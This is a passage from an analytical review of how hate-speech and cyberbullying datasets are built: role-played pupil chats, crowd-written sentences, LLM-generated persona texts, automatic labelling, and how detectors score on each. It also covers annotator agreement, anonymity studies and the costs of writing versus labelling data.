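Sprugnoli, Menini and colleagues (2018) used a similar method with Italian pupils. The pupils played a victim, bullies and supporters of each side in WhatsApp groups, starting from one of four stories. In one, a shy boy invites his classmates to see him dance in a ballet. In another, a good student reports classmates for bringing cigarettes to school. Experts then labelled the messages by type of bullying.

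Such projects take a lot of organising. For *Creating a Multimodal Dataset of Images and Text to Study Abusive Language* (2020), researchers repeated the WhatsApp exercise with Italian pupils aged 15 to 18, who also wrote abusive comments on pictures. Ninety-five pupils took part in the picture task. The researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers beforehand, then held two or three meetings with each class, attended by social scientists, computational linguists and teachers. The schools also used the meetings to teach pupils about cyberbullying.

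*Leveraging machine translation for crosslingual finegrained cyberbullying classification amongst preadolescents* describes machine-translating the Italian chats into English to train an English detector without recruiting English-speaking children.

### Language models in the same roles

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten of these translated chats with 120 conversations written by language models. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40, based on the same four stories. Each had 11 characters: a victim, two bullies, and four supporters on each side. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe an older generation.

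The pupils' chats that Kazemi and colleagues call "authentic" are machine translations of role-play. The study therefore measures how closely language models imitate children who are acting. Some differences may come from the translation, which is particularly likely to distort slang and jokes.

The generated chats matched the pupils' chats well in broad structure. Each role wrote about the same share of the messages, and in all of them the bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than the victim. The details differed more. In the table, the first four rows give the share of a role's messages or words, and the last three come from human judges.

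| | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies' messages that are humorous | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Victim's supporters' messages that are humorous | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Victim's supporters' messages that defend or apologise | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Bullies' words that are "you" or similar | 7.5% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Excerpts judged to contain bullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
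| Plausible roles (1 to 5) | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Plausible teenage exchange (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

When language models wrote the messages of the victim's supporters, the supporters did little but defend the victim. Pupils in the same role also joked and attacked, and they gave orders and made accusations more often than the bullies did, apparently because children in a group chat get drawn into the quarrel.

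The three models also failed to match the pupils' level of aggression, in different ways. GPT-4o's characters swore much less than the pupils, and Grok-2's swore far more. The profanity rate for bullies was 37.6 per cent in Grok-2's chats and 8.7 per cent in the pupils'. Kazemi and colleagues define this rate as a share of words, but 37.6 per cent looks more like a share of messages. Llama 3.3's bullies came close to the pupils' rate, at 8.9 per cent, but its bullies' supporters swore less than half as much as the pupils in that role.

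One of the study's main measures hides such differences in level. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two sets of shares, P and Q, through their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. Suppose bullies swear 8 times per 100 words and victims 2 times in one set of chats, and 32 and 8 times in another. The bullies' share of the total rate is 80 per cent in both sets, so the divergence is 0, although everyone swears four times as much in the second. By this measure, Grok-2 came closest to the pupils in how it divided toxicity among the roles, but it exaggerated the level of toxicity, and its error in the level was larger than that of either of the other two models.

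The models had even more trouble imitating the timing of toxicity. In the pupils' chats, toxicity rose and fell several times before declining towards the end. The correlation between this pattern and the one in the models' chats was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for Llama 3.3 and −0.33 for Grok-2. The pupils' pattern is itself uncertain because it comes from only ten chats.

### How people judged the realism

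Three academics, one from social science and two from computer science, rated 99 excerpts of 20 messages each without knowing which were generated. They scored Llama 3.3's excerpts almost the same as the pupils' for plausibility as exchanges between teenagers, and the other two models' excerpts about 0.3 points lower.

These ratings are weak evidence. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.03 for this question. Nearly all ratings were 4 or 5, so the raters agreed that the excerpts were generally plausible but not on which were more plausible. The raters were also adults judging how teenagers talk. Teenagers might have noticed that the victim's friends didn't joke.

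A third of GPT-4o's excerpts contained no recognisable bullying, although every conversation was supposed to be about it. Labelling the excerpts by what the model was told to write would therefore have produced many wrong labels.

### Detectors trained on human text

If generated hate speech resembles what people write, existing detectors should recognise it. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand, and 46 per cent were hateful. The comparison set was human-written posts from Measuring Hate Speech. The table gives macro F1 for four of the detectors.

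| Detector | All generated text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate (trained on tweets) | 86.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 85.2 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| Detector from *Learning from the Worst* | 82.5 | 84.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Perspective API | 82.1 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 67.9 |

All eight detectors scored higher on the generated texts than on the human-written ones. The detectors could therefore recognize generated hate speech, but this doesn't show that the texts were realistic. Annotator agreement on the generated texts was high (alpha = 0.846), so most of them were easy for people to classify too. Measuring Hate Speech grades posts by severity, and converting those grades into two classes puts borderline posts in both.

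GPT-4 was the exception: Perspective API correctly identified only 46.3 per cent of its harmless texts as harmless, compared with 81.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, often for emphasis, while only 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's did. Labelling errors didn't explain the gap, since the researchers agreed almost perfectly on GPT-4's texts (alpha was 0.961).

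Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer language models. But two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers' instructions may have caused the swearing as much as the model did. The result is better evidence that these detectors, too, wrongly classify text as hateful because it contains rude words.

### Personas in place of a crowd

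Paid writers supply variety because they are different people. In *PersonaHate* (November 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to replace that variety with personas, short descriptions of imagined speakers. They had a language model read hateful posts from the website 4chan and describe the likely author of each, which produced about 257,000 personas. They added 200,000 from a general collection to include people with ordinary jobs and interests.

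A program then selected 2,285 personas, each time choosing the one least like those it already had. Eight language models wrote short favourable and unfavourable statements about 34 identity groups in the voice of each persona.

The personas made the texts more varied. The average distance in meaning between two texts by the same model was 0.58 with personas and 0.42 without, where 0 means identical. The more two personas differed, the more their texts tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.61.

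But a single model imitating 2,000 people still has its own writing habits, which a detector can learn, as detectors learned those of individual annotators in *Learning from the Worst*. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training detectors on 10,000 texts about five groups. The average F1 on four benchmarks was 72.4 when one model had written all the texts and 76.4 when eight had, so using several models helped even though personas were already in use.

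### Labels from six automatic judges

PersonaHate fixes the topic before the text is written, as APEACH does, but assigns the label afterwards. Four language models and two moderation tools classified each text, which counted as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful. Although half of the requests were for negative views, only 14 per cent of the 791,283 usable texts were hateful. Many of the texts written in response to those requests were evidently too mild to count, or not really negative. The researchers then drew a training set of 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group.

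Three people checked 400 of the automatic labels, and their majority agreed with 87 per cent of them. The labels matched the human majority on 98 per cent of the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but on only about 61 per cent of the other 119. The labels are therefore reliable mainly where the answer is obvious. The sample deliberately included many texts on which the six judges had been divided, so disputed texts are probably less common in the full dataset.

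The generated texts were fairly convincing. People thought humans had written 59 per cent of a sample, and they rated the texts 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 4.47 for real posts from HateXplain.

### Scores on human-written and generated benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on three human-written datasets (HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset) and on the generated texts from HateBench. They report that further training on PersonaHate raised the average score of every existing detector they tried. The result changes if we separate the human-written benchmarks from the generated one. This table gives F1 for the hateful class, averaged over the three human-written datasets.

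| Detector | Human-written, before | Human-written, after | Generated, before | Generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT) | 69.6 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 86.8 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 69.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| *Learning from the Worst* | 73.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 85.8 |

The first four had already been trained on hate speech or toxicity data. They gained between 4 and 11 points on generated text but at most 2 on human-written text, where Cardiff-RoBERTa lost almost a point. HateBench is also similar to PersonaHate, since it covers the same 34 groups and two researchers worked on both. For a website that already has a detector trained on human text, PersonaHate offers little improvement in detecting hate speech written by its users.

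Llama 3.1 gained nearly eight points on both kinds of text. It is a general language model that had previously only been prompted, so the training may have taught it the task and the usual definition of hate speech as much as anything about hateful language.

PersonaHate is more impressive as training data. A RoBERTa detector trained only on its texts averaged 70.4 on the human-written datasets, compared with 73.8 for the RoBERTa detector from *Learning from the Worst*. The older detector had an advantage on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, which were among the data used in its project. Without those tweets, the averages are 68.3 for the PersonaHate detector and 69.6 for the older one, so texts written and labelled by machines came close to the trained annotators' entries, at least on the two remaining datasets.

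Both comparisons leave out the hard cases that annotators labelled merely offensive. Zhang and colleagues also used HateXplain to choose the rule of four votes out of six, so the scores on HateXplain are not entirely independent of how they made the training set.

Generated text can also help with new subjects. For a benchmark on hatred related to masks, vaccines, the war in Ukraine and other recent topics, researchers generated 540 labelled texts and trained three detectors on them. F1 rose from 61.0 to 76.7 for Llama 3.1, from 61.1 to 72.7 for Cardiff-RoBERTa and from 63.2 to 69.9 for the *Learning from the Worst* detector. A few hundred human-written posts might have helped as much, but nobody tested that. The topics were also several years old by 2026, so the models' training data probably included plenty of text about them, whereas it would include much less about an insult coined last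 week.

### Which faults remain

Workers paid per sentence have a reason to save effort by writing short, obvious sentences. Using language models removes that incentive, and nobody has to spend days inventing abuse. Eight models can also write far more than 154 workers. But the models' texts share other weaknesses with paid writing. Models given a role tend to produce a simplified version of it, like the defenders who only defend, and the resulting texts are often easier to label than real ones.

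PersonaHate also has a milder form of a fault in the 2019 chatbot datasets, because its harmless and hateful texts come from different mixes of sources. The eight models differed greatly in how often they refused to write and in how hateful their texts were. By the published counts, the three commercial models wrote about 23 per cent of the harmless texts but only 5 per cent of the hateful ones. A detector could therefore learn to treat a commercial model's style as a sign of harmless text. The researchers balanced the training set by identity group but describe no similar balancing by writer.

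Refusals are a new problem. Some paid workers individually avoid topics they find awkward, but a company's safety training affects every text its model writes. This training probably explains both why GPT-4o's bullies were mild and why commercial models produced few hateful texts. The remaining texts come disproportionately from models with weaker restrictions, such as Grok-2, which produced more aggression than the pupils had shown.

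Another new problem is that the same models can both write and label the texts. Four of PersonaHate's six judges were also among its eight writers, and GPT-4o labelled all the generated bullying, including its own. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of veiled insult will seldom generate it as an example of abuse, and will label any it generates by accident as harmless. Having several models vote on the labels helps only if they miss different kinds of insult. Human checks of the finished labels can catch mislabelled texts, but not the kinds of hatred that none of the models wrote.

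## Anonymity, style, topics and labels across the datasets

The table compares eight of the datasets by who could identify the writers, what shaped their style, what determined the topics and where the labels came from.

| Dataset | Who could identify the writers | What shaped the style | What fixed the topics | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP! | The news site | Commenting on celebrity news | The most-read stories, then downvotes | A majority of three readers |
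| Tweets found with 17 search terms | Twitter, and anyone who recognised the account | Posting on Twitter | The search terms | The researchers, with an outside reviewer |
| HateDay | As above | Posting on Twitter | Whatever people discussed that day | A panel of three readers |
| APEACH | The crowdsourcing platform | Paid writing with no style requested | A list of ten | The writer's assignment, subject to three checkers |
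| Free chatbot messages (2019) | At least the crowdsourcing platform | A request for something offensive | Mostly the writers | The writer's assignment |
| *Learning from the Worst* | The researchers | Trying to fool a detector, later by imitating real posts | The writers, guided by a list of groups | The writer, checked by colleagues |
| Acted bullying | The organisers | Playing a role in a group | An opening story or post | Readers, message by message |
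| PersonaHate | (No human writers) | Language models imitating personas | A list of 34 groups | A vote of six automatic judges |

### What anonymity and payment do to writers

BEEP!'s commenters were anonymous only to other readers, and APEACH's workers only to the researchers. In each case, one company could link the text to an account, so the "cloak of anonymity" that Moon and colleagues associate with toxic comments was only partial.

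Commenters and paid workers differed more in their audience. Commenters write for other readers, and perhaps for the celebrity, and can win upvotes or provoke replies. Paid workers write for a dataset, and three checkers review each sentence.

Yang and colleagues suspected that people would hold back if researchers knew their names, and experiments on prejudice give this some support. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) offered people a bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Fewer accepted when they expected a surveyor to see their choice, though this difference disappeared when participants thought Donald Trump was more popular. *Narratives of Migration and Political Polarization*, by Levi, Bayerlein and colleagues, found that people in a representative sample of 1,226 Germans avoided endorsing anti-migration narratives in public,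 especially if they were on the left or in the centre.

However, both experiments measured opinions that people were willing to acknowledge as their own. A worker told to write something hateful can point to the instructions, while a donor can't. The 20 annotators of *Learning from the Worst* produced 22,262 hateful entries for researchers who knew their identities. Trained employees evidently don't need anonymity to write hate speech, but strangers earning a few dollars might.

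From July 2007, a South Korean law required the largest websites to verify users' real names before letting them post. Most sites still displayed nicknames, so the company knew who a user was but other readers did not. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim measured the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words on a political forum that displayed nicknames. The share fell from 5.16 per cent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 per cent in the 60 days after. Around the same date a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 per cent. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed.

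The results for individual users are mixed. Among people who had sworn in the month before the law, those who had posted only once became less likely to swear again, but the most frequent posters became more likely to. Some of the overall fall in swearing may therefore come from a change in who was posting. Counting swear words also misses prejudice that is expressed politely.

Anonymity can also make people conform more. The Coral Project's *The Real Name Fallacy* describes a review of 16 laboratory studies, which found that people were on average more sensitive to group norms when they were harder to identify. In a hostile comment section, people who conform write hostile comments. For a paid writer, the closest equivalent to a group norm is the instruction and any examples that come with it.

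Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, tested how other people's comments affect what people write. They paid 180 German crowdworkers three euros each to comment anonymously on pictures about refugees, feminism and other disputed subjects, without asking for hate speech. About 6 per cent of the comments were hostile when the thread already contained hostile ones, but only 1 per cent were when the researchers had removed those. When the thread showed only friendly comments, 4 per cent were hostile, and the difference from 6 per cent could be chance. APEACH's guidelines also contained examples, which may have influenced even workers who didn't copy them.

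Payment may matter mainly because of the people it attracts. When a review website began paying for reviews, the reviews became more positive and their quality fell, according to *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*. Existing reviewers wrote less often but no worse, so the fall in quality apparently came from newcomers. Product reviews are very different from hate speech, but people paid to write hate speech may also differ from those who post it unpaid. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter expect crowdworkers, if anything, to write less hate speech.

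### Consent, licences and the burden of handling abuse

The commenters in BEEP! wrote for other readers, and there is no sign that anyone asked their permission to use the comments in research. Researchers usually know little about such writers. Park and colleagues, for example, had no demographic information about the commenters in K-HATERS and could only assume that most were Korean.

Collected text also affects the people it is about. BEEP! keeps insults aimed at real entertainers in circulation, although the portal closed the comment section they came from to protect those entertainers. A sentence written from a prompt usually attacks a group or an invented person, and the writer can leave out personal details, as APEACH's workers had to.

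Researchers who collect tweets often share only the tweet IDs, and anyone who uses the dataset later downloads the text from the site. This gives the people who wrote the tweets some control, because a deleted tweet drops out of later copies. But two teams may then be testing on different versions of the same dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski list this kind of decline over time among the known problems with abuse datasets.

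Commissioned text is easier to license than text collected from the web, because the workers can agree to publication before they write. Their privacy still needs protection, particularly when a dataset lists each writer's age and gender, as one copy of APEACH does.

The claim that text written by crowd workers spares annotators distress is weaker. Reading abuse can be harmful, and Kiritchenko and colleagues report high rates of burnout, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among content moderators. Each of APEACH's three checkers read 4,023 sentences, about half meant to be hateful, while the eight workers who labelled most of BEEP! read about 3,000 comments each, more than half hateful or offensive. Invented insults may be less upsetting because they have no real victim, but that is a guess.

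Annotators of random samples read far more text, but relatively little of it is hateful. HateDay's annotators must have found the work tedious, but each hour of it was probably less distressing.

Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on annotators' wellbeing and paid almost 50 per cent more than the local living wage. They kept the team small partly because it would have been hard to train and protect more people, but detectors learned the writing habits of so small a team. From the third round, the annotators also had to read real hate sites for material, which added to the burden of writing abuse.

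### A free style is not always a varied one

Yang and colleagues didn't prescribe a style for APEACH's sentences, and they give this as one reason why the dataset depends less on a domain. But people can still write alike, especially if they are filling in the same web form for the same pay.

A comment under a news story can rely on the story for part of its meaning. Under a story about parking fines, "Northporters again, of course" is a complete insult. A crowd worker filling in an empty box has no story to react to, so the sentence has to state the subject as well as the prejudice. APEACH therefore probably contains few replies or running jokes, even though no rule excluded them. BEEP! does contain comments that depend on an article, but its annotators didn't see the articles and may have labelled some of these comments harmless.

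Variety also depends on how many people wrote the text. At most 154 people wrote the sentences in APEACH's main session, while BEEP!'s comments come from up to 1,580 articles and probably from far more writers. BEEP! may therefore vary more in personal writing habits, while APEACH may vary more in tone because it includes polite prejudice as well as swearing. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between generated texts. Applying the same measure to samples of equal size from APEACH and BEEP! would at least show which covers a wider range of content.

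Unrealistic text can still be useful for training. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), two annotators judged 1,120 generated texts. They never found the sentences from one method realistic, yet that method produced the most useful training data of those tried with T5, an older language model. Test data does need to be realistic, because a test score is supposed to predict how a detector will do on real text.

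### Balanced topics and real frequencies

A fixed list of topics such as APEACH's ensures that each topic has enough sentences to show where a detector fails. In a random sample, disability might account for only a handful of hateful texts, too few to give a reliable score. But a detector's average score over a balanced list reflects how well it works on a site only if the topics are about equally common there.

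SoongsilBERT-Base's F1 scores on APEACH's ten topics average 83.6. A site might have 60 per cent of its relevant comments on gender stereotypes, 20 per cent on sexual orientation or identity, and the rest spread equally over the other eight topics. Weighting the scores by these proportions gives about 80. This figure is approximate because F1 scores don't combine exactly, but it shows how a balanced test can overstate a detector's performance on a site when the detector is weak on the site's main topic.

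Weighting also cannot make up for a topic that is missing from the list, as politics is from APEACH's.

Estimating how much hate a site contains, or how many of a detector's flags would be wrong, requires real frequencies. A random or correctly weighted sample provides them, but BEEP! does not, because its researchers selected popular articles and comments that readers had downvoted.

Frequencies also change with a site's rules. Kang, Kuo and Grossklags (2022), in *Closing Pandora's Box on Naver*, found that after the portal introduced its own measures against abuse, users interacted less and the share of negative comments fell. An estimate made before those measures would be out of date.

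### The writer's intention and the reader's judgement

People who label someone else's post have to guess whether a remark was ironic or a slur was affectionate, which is harder when the writer uses an unfamiliar dialect. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that some leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and that the bias against African American English was larger. Vidgen and Derczynski describe research that traces such bias to widely used training datasets. Labels from the writers themselves would avoid such misreadings of intent.

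Moderators can't rely on a writer's intentions. Someone who posts a slur as a joke may think it harmless, and the people it refers to may disagree. Since a site has to decide what its users should see, the judgement of well-chosen readers is usually closer than the writer's to what a moderation system needs to predict.

Yang and colleagues write in one place that they dropped the sentences all three of APEACH's checkers rejected, and in another that they gave those from the main session the opposite label. If the 116 rejected sentences that were meant to be harmless are in the dataset as hateful, they make up about 6 per cent of its hateful sentences. They would also be among its most interesting examples, because their writers expressed prejudice while trying not to.

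High agreement on written text may simply mean that the text is easy. Suppose that a reader labels a clear text correctly 95 per cent of the time and labels a borderline one at random. Two readers then agree on 90.5 per cent of clear texts and half of borderline ones. If the two labels are equally common overall, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and the result depends heavily on the mix of texts:

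| Borderline texts | Readers agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.41 |

Readers are equally careful with both kinds of dataset. A crowd worker assigned to write a hateful sentence has good reason to avoid borderline cases, whereas people commenting online write whatever they want to say.

Crowdworkers' text is not always easy to label. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's crowdworkers commented freely, without assigned labels. When three readers judged whether the comments contained hate speech, alpha was only 0.40, though it was 0.69 when they rated hostility on a nine-point scale. Alpha can also be lower when hate speech is rare, so the result is not directly comparable with those from datasets that are half hateful. Still, it suggests that agreement on crowd-written hate speech is high mainly because writers are assigned a label. This fits *Learning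 from the Worst*, where agreement fell once annotators began imitating real posts.

### Does prompted writing remove the domain or add one?

Yang and colleagues hope their method will help build "domain-agnostic" detection. Their best argument is that no language model has an advantage on newly written sentences, so the ranking of models should be fairer.

They also ran a small experiment that supports this argument, fine-tuning two language models on APEACH and testing them on BEEP!'s 471 validation comments, the reverse of their main comparison. KcBERT-Large, which was pretrained on news comments, scored 78.9, and KoELECTRA scored 75.0. KcBERT led by almost the same margin when both models were trained on BEEP!, but the two were nearly tied when tested on APEACH. KcBERT's advantage therefore seems to depend on the test comments rather than on the labelled training data. However, both comparisons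 on BEEP! use the same 471 comments, so if those comments happen to favour KcBERT by chance, they would inflate its lead in both.

After training on APEACH, both models scored about four points lower on BEEP! than after training on BEEP! itself. The loss is modest, given that the APEACH training set is less than half the size and has few of the plain insults that BEEP! also counts. Sentences written by crowd workers apparently prepared the models fairly well for real comments.

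One objection is that written sentences also come from a particular setting, the writing task. The writers all follow similar instructions, for the same pay and with no real audience, and a detector can learn the resulting patterns. Changing the instruction alone changed the style of the 2019 chatbot messages, and detectors in *Learning from the Worst* did worse on sentences from annotators whose work they had not been trained on. A benchmark of written sentences could therefore favour some models for reasons as specific to their source as a news site's slang.

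Researchers who generate hate speech with language models accept a version of this objection. Zhang and colleagues do not intend PersonaHate to replace human-written benchmarks, which better capture the norms of particular platforms. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) suggests that text from real interactions may become more valuable, because language models can get worse when trained on too much of their own output.

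The low scores on gender and sexuality also fit the objection better than Yang and colleagues' conclusion. They show at most that APEACH's style differs from BEEP!'s, which would also be true of sentences from any other single source. Yang and colleagues treat them as a sign that APEACH covers a wider range of styles.

Prompted writing seems to weaken the link between a benchmark and a particular pretraining corpus, but the benchmark still depends on its domain. It is still unclear how much the writers' own domain affects the ranking of models. If two teams built datasets with different prompts, writers and platforms, and language models ranked in the same order on both, that would be much better evidence of generality than similarity to two pretraining corpora.

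### Writing and labelling on the same budget

*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) directly compares the two methods for a different task, natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Every Northporter drove home" implies that some people drove and contradicts "No Northporter drove", but it doesn't establish whether the Northporters were tired.

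For the written examples, crowdworkers read a sentence from a news archive or Wikipedia and wrote three others, one for each possible answer. For the alternatives, programs paired existing sentences and crowdworkers only labelled the pairs. One program paired similar sentences from the same source. Another took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and a second language, and translated the non-English one into English.

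Workers earned 30 or 40 cents for a written sentence and 15 or 17.5 cents for a label. The same budget ($1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia) therefore bought either about 3,000 written examples or more than 6,000 labelled pairs. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each set and measured its accuracy on nine test sets. The last two columns average their published results by type of test.

| Training data | All nine tests | Three ordinary written tests | Three paired tests |
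|---|---|---|---|
| News, written | 56.6 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| News, paired by similarity | 52.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Wikipedia, written | 53.6 | 68.4 | 60.6 |
| Wikipedia, paired by similarity | 53.8 | 63.2 | 66.3 |
| Wikipedia, paired by translation | 48.7 | 51.4 | 62.0 |

(The remaining three tests contain sentences written to fool a model, and all five versions of RoBERTa did no better on them than guessing.)

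On average, writing scored almost four points higher on news and tied with similarity pairing on Wikipedia, despite having half as many examples. Vania and colleagues concluded that writing was still the best known method. However, six of the nine tests in that average consist of written examples, and RoBERTa did better on written tests after training on written sentences and on paired tests after training on paired ones. The method of making the examples acted much like a domain. The paired tests have only about 220 examples each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for both news and Wikipedia.

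In a further experiment, Vania and colleagues used tests built by neither method. They trained RoBERTa on each set, then on five other language tasks. The written sets changed its average score on those tasks by +0.3 and −0.5 points, while the paired sets lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3. This favours writing, although with BERT all five sets helped by about the same small amount.

Both methods also produced artifacts. Words such as "never" and "no" were common in written contradictions. Among the paired examples, sentences that followed from each other shared far more words than the rest. Individual labels matched the majority label 76 to 79 per cent of the time on written examples and 73 to 74 per cent on paired ones, so written text may be somewhat easier to label.

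These results apply only partly to hate speech. A program paired real sentences whose writers had never meant one to follow from the other, and some of the paired sets' poor results may come from bad pairing. Collecting hateful comments involves no pairing, because each comment is already complete when researchers find it.

Hate speech, however, is harder to collect than these pairs because it is rare. Even the least common answer made up more than a fifth of each paired training set, so paying for labels bought plenty of examples of all three answers. Spending the same money on labelling random tweets would yield very few hateful ones, so researchers would need a filter. The result of an equal-budget comparison would then depend on the filter they chose.

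The writers' knowledge also matters more for hate speech. Any fluent crowdworker can write a sentence that contradicts another, but may not know the coded insults used on a particular forum. A comparison for hate speech would have to consider the workers' distress as well as cost, since a cheaper method could distress them more.
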